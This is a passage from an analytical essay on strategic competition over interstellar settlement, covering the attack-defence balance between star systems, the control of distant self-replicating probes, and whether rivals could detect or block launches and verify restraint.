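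The factory's best protection might be that nobody knows which asteroid it is on. A projectile at 0.9c that detected the factory from a light year away might have to shift its path by three Earth–Sun distances, which would take a sideways speed of about 13 kilometres a second. If it detected the factory only at 1,000 Earth–Sun distances, the same shift would take about 800 kilometres a second, far more than any existing rocket could provide. But a growing factory gives off more and more heat, so it couldn't stay hidden for long.

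The philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that settlers spread across space would be likely to fight even if they all wanted peace. As their bodies, cultures and goals came to differ, they would find it hard to trust one another. Each settlement would see its neighbours' defences as possible preparations for an attack. No government could keep order across light years, and with billions of settled worlds, a victim might not know whom to punish. Since defences have often lagged behind weapons, striking first could look like the safest choice.

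Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compares a settled solar system to Polynesia with hydrogen bombs. According to Centauri Dreams' review *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney wants to prohibit space colonies altogether. His comparison fits neighbouring planets better than stars, which are much farther apart.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that aggression comes from natural selection and that beings no longer shaped by it would be more peaceful. His argument offers little reassurance if rival powers send the probes, because those powers could write their rivalry into the probes' instructions.

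Torres's worry about identifying attackers is also less serious in a race between two powers, since each would know who had struck. While both still had industry around the Sun, the victim could retaliate there within days or months instead of decades. But each would still have an incentive to strike early, because a power that waits ten years may face a thousand times as much industry.

### Why an established system is harder to take

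An attacker ten light years away sees a system as it was ten years ago, and a projectile at 0.9c takes another 11 years to get there. If the target doubles every year, it will have grown two-million-fold in those 21 years. Onboard sensors could update the aim, but the attacker would have to guess how many projectiles to send when launching them.

The defender can also rebuild before the attacker learns what happened. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the defender's industry, the remainder could regrow to its former size in a little over three years by doubling every year, while news of the damage would take ten years to reach the attacker. Even after losing 99.9 per cent, the defender would recover in ten years, provided that the surviving factories could still make everything they needed.

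Invaders who want to keep the system have to slow down, which makes them easy to see. Millidge notes that a braking rocket points its exhaust at the defender and that a magnetic sail gives off heat as it drags through gas. A probe that braked steadily from 0.8c over one light year would give about 18 months' warning. It would then have to build its own industry near the defender's established one.

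The forum writer who divided the contest for the future into three stages estimates that a defender who already has a swarm needs only a fifth of the attacker's effort to hold out, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. This is the writer's judgement and is not based on a calculation. Before the defender has a swarm, the writer thinks, fights between newly arrived spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker, and the writer guesses that this period would last about 20 years. A 500-tonne replicator would have to double roughly every six months to build even a small swarm in that time.

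Ćirković thinks defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude, while Millidge expects only a small one between neighbouring stars. Millidge makes a stronger claim about war between galaxies, where an attacker in Andromeda would be aiming with information five million years old. Military writers disagree about whether attack or defence is stronger even in war between today's satellites. An article in The Space Review uses Clausewitz's theory of war to argue that defence is stronger.

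Wiblin (2026), who presents Millidge's argument in a video, concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. One viewer objected that an attacker with far more resources could overwhelm the defences. This objection is important for conflicts between star systems, because even if attacking took five times the resources of defending, an attacker with six systems could defeat a defender with one, if all the systems were equal and the defender had no allies.

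Lasers are the biggest problem for the defender's case, because the beam arrives together with the first light that could warn of it. Collectors could still dodge a narrow beam. If the attacker were five light years away, the information used to aim the beam would be ten years old when it arrived. A collector that changed its speed by one metre a second at the start of those ten years would be more than 300,000 kilometres from its expected position.

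The attacker could get round this by sweeping the beam across the entire swarm. Suppose each side has a swarm at Mercury's distance that catches a thousandth of its star's light, and the attacker turns a sixth of that into a laser beam. Destroying plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre should take no more than about a megajoule per square metre. The attacker could then sweep the whole area inside the swarm's orbit in about two days.

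The defender could save many collectors by turning them edge-on when the first ones burned, but would lose their power until the attack ended. Nobody has built a laser anywhere near this powerful, and aiming it would be extremely difficult. Still, a defence ratio of five to one looks optimistic for a thin swarm round a single star. Millidge recommends keeping spare factories and scattering industry among habitats that change course at random, which would use more energy but be much harder to hit.

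### Whether there is anything to gain by attacking

Sandberg's *Space races* avoids most of these questions by assuming that a defender would destroy what it owns rather than surrender it. The invader would then have spent resources on the attack and gained nothing, though Sandberg grants that this wouldn't deter an invader with other goals.

The threat would not be credible in the early years, because a factory of a few thousand tonnes can't destroy an asteroid belt. Even a complete swarm would need tens of millions of years of the star's output to pull the star apart, so the defender could not destroy the star, the most valuable prize, without Sandberg's perfect conversion of matter into energy. It could still wreck its own factories and collectors, and an invader would then have to build new ones from rock.

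Ćirković adds that attackers would have easier targets, because even if settlers had claimed and defended 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, at least a billion would still be free. This is a good reason not to fight over raw materials, but it doesn't remove the fear of what a neighbour might do later.

An attacker might also want to cause destruction for its own sake or to stop a rival from spreading. Ćirković expects such wars to be rare because they would take so many resources and because ideas are easier to spread by radio. Wiblin thinks an ideological attacker could often get what it wanted through negotiation or trade, using fewer resources. Both arguments are less convincing for a new settlement, where a few well-aimed projectiles could prevent centuries of competition.

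### What a lead on arrival is worth

Suppose that neither side attacks and both keep doubling until they run out of material. The leader's share of the system would be:

| Lead on arrival | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 67% | 99.98% |
| 10 years | 97% | 99.9% | almost all |
| 100 years | almost all | almost all | almost all |

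If industry doubles every year, a one-year lead gives the first arrival only twice as much industry as a newcomer. A rival could match that by landing two replicators, or destroy the first arrival's industry before it had any real defences. Unless industry doubles much faster than once a year, neither side could count on keeping the system to itself.

A ten-year lead is decisive against one latecomer of the same size, but a richer rival could send a fleet. Matching the leader would take about 1,000 replicators of 500 tonnes each. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion brakes, launching that many at 0.5c would take about 21 hours of output from a swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light. Overcoming a 20-year lead would take a million replicators and more than two years of output, and a 30-year lead would take a billion replicators and over 2,000 years. These figures leave out the work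 of building the fleet, but they suggest that sending more replicators stops being practical after the leader has doubled yearly for two or three decades.

After 100 years, the leader could have a swarm, stores of spare parts, and factories spread across the system. A latecomer would have almost nothing left to claim and very little chance of landing unnoticed. The main danger would then come from neighbouring systems with swarms, and a longer lead in one system would do little to protect against them. If industry doubled every month, the leader could reach a similar position in about four years, so even a one-year lead would be very valuable.

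### Whether the sender still controls its probes

A settlement can survive without belonging to its sender in any useful sense. If it is ten light years away, the sender waits at least 20 years for the answer to a question. A settlement that doubled every year would grow about a million-fold in that time, so the sender could not supervise its decisions as they arose.

Ćirković seems too optimistic in expecting serious divergence only when messages take thousands of years. He compares message delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, but news usually crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months, and distant governors still rebelled.

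*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* says that a probe must, among other things, keep to its original instructions, but sets this problem aside to focus on physics. It suggests storing vital information both in error-correcting memory and as engravings in very durable material. That would help prevent copying errors, but instructions can be bad even if they are copied perfectly. For example, a command to defend the sender's claim might not cover what to do if the sender had made peace, split in two or ceased to exist.

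Letting probes accept new orders would help with such cases, but a rival that seized the sender's secret codes at home could then take over distant settlements by radio. Probes that refused all new orders would be safe from this, but nobody could correct their mistakes or call off a war. Two settlements at the same star could also negotiate within hours, and might reach a truce that neither sender would have approved.

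Sandberg warns in *Space races* that coordination cannot be enforced over large distances, so starting with poor rules, or none, could lead to enormous waste. Rivals who want their probes to share a system peacefully would therefore do best to agree on terms before launch and build them into both sides' instructions.

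## Whether rivals could see a launch coming and stop it

Rivals can agree on terms before a launch only if each can check what the other is preparing. Most of the preparations are too large to hide easily, but the first ones are small, and nearly all of them have ordinary uses.

### The sign each step would leave

Industrial growth on Earth would be the easiest to see. Commercial satellites can pick out objects 30 centimetres across, and radar satellites work through cloud and darkness. Each extra terawatt would require 25,000 square kilometres of Binder's plastic solar panels, about the area of Sicily. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's light fusion probe at 0.8c with energy stored over five weeks would require about 15 million square kilometres of panels, a tenth of Earth's land.

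Rockets are also conspicuous. According to Goswami's *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* (2026), the satellites of the US Space-Based Infrared System detect launches within seconds. But a rocket's flame doesn't reveal its cargo, and a seed factory could travel on very few rockets. NASA's 100-tonne design would need about 400 tonnes in low orbit, or three flights of a rocket that carries 150 tonnes. The less of itself a factory can make, the more launches there are for rivals to notice. A lunar factory that grew to a million tonnes while importing 4 per cent of its mass would need more than 1,000 flights.

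A running factory gives off heat. Ellery assumes that each 20-tonne module of a lunar factory would use two megawatts. At that rate, a million-tonne factory in the asteroid belt would give off as much heat as an asteroid 26 kilometres across. On an asteroid 100 kilometres across, it would add only about 7 per cent to the asteroid's own heat. A 100-tonne seed could therefore double 13 times there without standing out. After ten more doublings, it would give off as much heat as an asteroid 800 kilometres across, almost the size of Ceres.

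Collectors near the Sun follow a similar pattern. In the reconstruction of the Mercury scheme, they cover 230,000 square kilometres after 15 years, the area of a disc 540 kilometres across, and could then power the launch of one light probe. Five years later they cover nearly three times the area of Mercury's disc, and anyone measuring the heat from Mercury's neighbourhood would notice.

A coilgun that launched probes at 0.8c would be 61 million kilometres long, even if it accelerated them at 100,000 g. If its coils formed a strip one metre wide, as far from Earth as the Sun is, a telescope on Earth would blur each stretch of about 700 kilometres into a single point. Each point would reflect about as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid, and more than 80,000 of them would lie in a straight line. A laser launcher could be far more compact.

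### The heat of one launch

A launcher that is 50 per cent efficient wastes as much energy as it gives the probe. For the light fusion probe at 0.8c that is $9 \times 10^{20}$ joules. If the heat escapes over one day, its average power is

$$\frac{9 \times 10^{20}\text{ J}}{86{,}400\text{ s}} \approx 10^{16}\text{ watts}$$

At the distance from Earth to the Sun, this spreads out to

$$\frac{10^{16}}{4\pi\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4 \times 10^{-8}\text{ watts per square metre}$$

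The launch would deliver about one and a half times as much energy as a star of magnitude zero, which delivers about $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre. Vega, one of the brightest stars in the sky, is roughly that bright. Most of the launch's energy would arrive as infrared, which people can't see but telescopes can detect.

A day is a reasonable guess for a coilgun. The waste comes to about 15 gigajoules for each metre of track, enough to warm 65 tonnes of iron by 500 °C. The track would have to be very heavy to survive, and it would then take hours or days to cool. Releasing the heat more slowly makes the launch fainter:

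| Launch | Time over which heat escapes | Energy received, compared with a zero-magnitude star | Width of a body at Earth's distance from the Sun that gives off the same heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light probe at 0.8c | 7 minutes | 300 times | 45,000 km |
| Light probe at 0.8c | 1 day | 1.5 times | 3,100 km (nearly the Moon) |
| Light probe at 0.8c | 5 weeks | 1/24 | 530 km |
| Light probe at 0.8c | 1 year | 1/250 | 160 km |
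| 20-kilogram probe at 0.5c | 1 day | 1/2,200 | 55 km |

A slow launch is dimmer but gives telescopes longer to find it. The slower probe in the last row, which carries the same 30-gram replicator, is the hardest to catch.

The launcher could also hide in the Sun's glare. From Earth, anything at Mercury's distance appears within 28 degrees of the Sun, where most telescopes can't safely look. This works only against observers near Earth, so a rival with a telescope on the far side of the Sun would have a clear view.

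Radiators can direct heat away from an observer, since a flat panel gives off almost none towards anyone who sees it edge-on. At 1,000 kelvin, one-sided radiators for the one-day launch would cover about 180,000 square kilometres. Confining the heat to a cone that extends 10 degrees either side of its axis would take more than 30 times that area at the same temperature, and the launch would look far brighter to anyone inside the cone. A sender could hide from one planet this way, but hardly from telescopes spread around the solar system.

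### What instruments can detect in 2026

Surveys have catalogued more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, but have found fewer than half of those wider than 140 metres. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, can photograph the whole sky visible from its site every few nights and should find many of the rest. Telescopes on the ground can look towards the Sun only briefly, at twilight. In 2013 a 20-metre asteroid approached undetected from that direction and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk.

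Infrared telescopes could measure the heat of a factory or a launch, but none of them watches the whole sky at once. NASA's SPHEREx takes six months to map it and could easily miss a source that lasts a day. The James Webb telescope can't point within 85 degrees of the Sun, and NEO Surveyor, an asteroid-finding telescope that NASA plans to launch no earlier than 2027, won't point within 45 degrees of it. All three would miss collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Solar observatories watch that part of the sky, and one, SOHO, has found more than 5,000 comets there. But they record visible light, and dark collectors would reflect very little of it.

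Military trackers concentrate on orbits close to Earth, where they can follow objects as small as about five or ten centimetres. Their coverage is much poorer towards the Moon. Before a discarded rocket stage hit the Moon in 2022, observers identified it first as SpaceX's and then as Chinese. In January 2025 astronomers announced a new near-Earth asteroid that turned out to be the Tesla car SpaceX launched in 2018.

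It is physically possible to close all of these gaps. A few infrared telescopes in different orbits around the Sun, designed to observe the sky near it, would close most of them.

### Why seeing is not understanding

Ellery expects self-replicating machines to leave very few traces on asteroids, which suggests they would be harder to detect. A factory that has to make all its own parts would need to avoid waste, so it would recycle its chemicals and either repair old machines or build them into new ones. The gases used to separate iron from nickel and cobalt would escape into space. Processing rock would leave clays, but these also form naturally, and digging scars would be hard to recognise on asteroids that are already heaps of rubble.

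He thinks the Moon would make a better base, because its gravity makes materials easier to handle. Nuclear reactors there would leave unusual ratios of thorium to particular forms of neodymium or barium. Inspectors would probably need samples from the site to detect these ratios.

Engines would be easier to detect. Ellery cites estimates that the X-rays from a fusion rocket would be detectable about one light year away, far beyond the planetary system. Radio waves from a braking magnetic sail would be detectable about 1,000 light years away. A probe launched by coilgun or laser avoids the X-ray signal because it keeps its own engine off until it arrives.

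Ellery is looking for alien visitors that may have left long ago. A rival's factory would still be running, with warm machinery, radio traffic, and ships coming and going. His work is therefore better evidence that inspectors couldn't work out what a factory had done in the past than that they couldn't find one that was still running.

Even so, rivals who found the equipment couldn't be sure what it was for. Asteroid mines could supply builders in Earth orbit, collectors could power data centres, and a large laser could push cargo between planets. The interstellar coilgun's length would be harder to explain. It would be more than a thousand times as long as a cargo track that accelerated loads at 10 g to 100 kilometres a second, which would need only about 50,000 kilometres. A large stockpile of tritium would also look suspicious. The light probe's brakes need about eight tonnes of it, whereas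 fusion power stations would burn most of their tritium as they made it.

The forum writer who rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm model thinks a first mover might pass for an asteroid miner for years. It could turn thin collectors edge-on to Earth, work on asteroids hidden behind the Sun, or claim that the collectors only powered the mine. The writer gives about a 20 per cent chance that somebody could hide the project this way, and even then not for long.

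Collectors could rarely hide by turning edge-on to Earth, because they also have to face the Sun. A collector at Mercury's distance can do both only twice in each circuit relative to Earth, which takes about four months. One in the asteroid belt never can, because Earth always appears within about 22 degrees of the Sun from there, so the collector's front would always be turned roughly towards Earth.

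A reader of the post objected that most of the technology doesn't exist yet. Developing it quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to keep secret. This objection is strong today but would be weaker after full automation, when millions of AI researchers could work inside data centres with very few people who might leak the work. Their test factories would still be hard to hide, though observers might mistake them for ordinary mining prototypes. The 20 per cent estimate seems reasonable for the early stages but much too high for a large swarm.

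### Keeping rivals out of orbit

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note by Moorhouse, asks whether somebody could seal off Earth by filling low orbit with debris. The number of fatal hits a rocket should expect on its way out is

$$E = n\,\sigma\,v\,T$$

where $n$ is the number of dangerous fragments per unit of volume, $\sigma$ is the rocket's cross-section, $v$ is its speed relative to the fragments and $T$ is the time it spends among them. Its chance of getting through is $e^{-E}$. A rocket now crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes and runs a risk of roughly one in two million. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, Moorhouse estimates 0.25 hits per launch. That would raise the cost of each successful launch by about 28 per cent.

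Debris released deliberately could be much worse. If there were enough to hit each launch ten times on average, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. Moorhouse says this would take 6,000 tonnes of fine debris, but his formula gives 59,000. His calculation also leaves out the speed of the debris. Including it, as he does for present-day risk, reduces the amount to about 12,000 tonnes, six times what the world's rockets carried to orbit in 2024.

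Shielding helps more than extra launches. A thin outer layer shatters a fragment before it reaches the main wall, so a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9 might need 10 to 15 tonnes of shielding instead of 75 tonnes of plain aluminium. If a rocket would otherwise take an average of 100 fatal hits, a shield that stopped 99 fragments in 100 would cut the average to one, and more than a third of launches would succeed. The finest debris falls out of orbit within days to months, so anyone using it to block launches would have to keep replacing it. Moorhouse thinks those trying to escape would more likely than not succeed.

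Putting thousands of tonnes of debris into orbit would take dozens of launches from sites that are hard to conceal, so other countries would probably have weeks to react. Debris sent from the Moon might give three to six months' warning, because it would have to pass through the upper atmosphere many times to settle into a low orbit. Forethought adds that rivals could use the time to launch their own craft, which would only have to delay the first mover. Once the first mover has a factory in space that needs no deliveries, sealing off Earth with debris can't stop it and would instead protect it from everyone else.

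In the version of *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space* posted on the forum LessWrong, Moorhouse writes that he has come to think debris matters much less than he first feared. He suspects there are better ways to block launches.

Rivals might try to stop a launch with interceptors in orbit. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the US think tank FPRI, describes American plans for large numbers of them. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are still firing. The US Air Force set up a programme to develop such weapons in 1961. A rocket bound for the Moon also has a boost phase, so interceptors might be able to stop it too. Rivals would need years to prepare and would then have only minutes to decide whether to fire, and the interceptors couldn't reach a payload that had left for deep space.

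Forethought's podcast on US launch dominance discusses whether the United States could use such a system to lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers or striking launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

### Stopping a launch from space

Once a power has industry in space, the remaining target for its rivals is the launcher. A coilgun launch lasts about seven minutes, and light takes more than eight to travel from the Sun to Earth. A rival that far from the launcher would see the launch begin only after the probe had gone, so it would have to act before the launch began. Its warning time would be the time the launcher takes to build, perhaps years, minus the months a spacecraft might need to reach it. A strike after the first launch could still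 prevent a second.

Laser launchers give rivals more time to respond. If a five-week launch were stopped halfway, the probe would travel at about 0.55c instead of 0.8c. It would reach the nearest star in 7.6 years instead of 5.3, with fuel to spare for braking. Rivals would therefore have to interfere early to do more than delay a probe that carries its own brakes.

The forum writer suggests that one side could also weaken a rival by building collectors closer to the Sun to shade the rival's swarm. Each side would then want the innermost orbit, until the heat became too great. But collectors at half the rival's distance would circle the Sun nearly three times as often, so they would not stay lined up with their targets. Shading the swarm continuously would take a complete band of collectors, and the rival would have years to notice it growing.

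Pursuit is possible for longer, and a chaser that only has to hit the probe needs no brakes. This is how soon after the launch a chaser or a laser pulse must leave to catch the probe before it reaches the nearest star:

| Speed of probe | Chaser at 0.9c | Chaser at 0.99c | Laser pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 3.7 years | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.8c | 7 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 0.9c | never | 5 months | 6 months |

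These are outer limits. The probe would be cold, dark and possibly only a centimetre wide, so a pursuer that hadn't tracked the launch precisely would have little chance of finding it. It would be easier to wait until braking makes the probe detectable, but by then the two sides would be fighting over a young settlement.

The least violent response is for rivals to launch their own probes. If they have a probe and launcher ready, they need no warning before the first launch. They can respond at any later time, but doing so becomes less useful as the first probe's lead grows. A country with a tested probe in reserve would have less reason to attack another country's launcher, though its rivals might find the reserve just as alarming.

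### Whether visibility makes restraint or war more likely

Restraint might be verifiable because the largest preparations are also the easiest to measure. An agreement could limit the area of collectors, the length of tracks or the power of lasers, and inspectors could check these without guessing what anyone intended. Moorhouse suggests inspecting rocket payloads under a system like the one for nuclear materials. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is also a precedent. It opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but it doesn't extend that right to a launcher floating in open space.

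The slower industry grows, the more time such limits give rivals to respond to a violation. If rivals agreed that nobody could have more than 1,000 square kilometres of collectors near the Sun, a cheat would need about eight doublings to reach the 230,000 that could power a light probe. The others would have eight years to respond if industry doubled every year, but only eight months if it doubled every month, and an inspection ship might not arrive in that time.

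The opposing argument is that a visible launcher is a target, and that rivals have only a limited time to attack it. Suppose a government thinks being shut out of space forever would be ten times as bad as a war. If it were sure that an attack would work, it would prefer to attack whenever it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that a new laser or track was meant to shut it out. Because this equipment has many ordinary uses, a government could easily become that suspicious. The builder would expect an attack and might hide the work, rush it, or strike first.

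Defending the launcher could make this worse. CGSR (2025), a workshop summary from a research centre at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, recommends that the United States avoid building separate space systems for attack and defence. Combining them may save money, but rivals would be unable to tell whether a system was meant for attack or defence. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes a similar escalation already under way. Cheap launches have made American missile defence in space more feasible, and China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and an orbital bombardment system meant to get past any such defence.

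Some responses are less dangerous than others. Fox (2026) reports in *An Opportunity of Global Significance for the US Space Force* that the service's planning framework includes a role for temporary and reversible measures in denying an opponent control of space. These would give both sides a chance to back down. Filling low orbit with debris would make backing down harder, because it would destroy the satellites that warn of missiles and help to verify treaties. Moorhouse expects that loss to make a first strike more tempting.

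Being able to watch each other seems more likely to help rivals show restraint if industry doubles yearly and their telescopes and inspectors are in place before anyone builds a large swarm. If industry doubles monthly, the fear of acting too late would probably outweigh the benefits of seeing more. Either way, limits on collectors and tracks wouldn't cover the smallest launch. If someone could build a 30-gram replicator with a fusion brake, a laser of a few hundred gigawatts, about 1 per cent of the power the world uses now, might bring it to 0.5c in five weeks, provided that the beam could stay on the sail. An agreement would therefore also have to cover replicators and large lasers.
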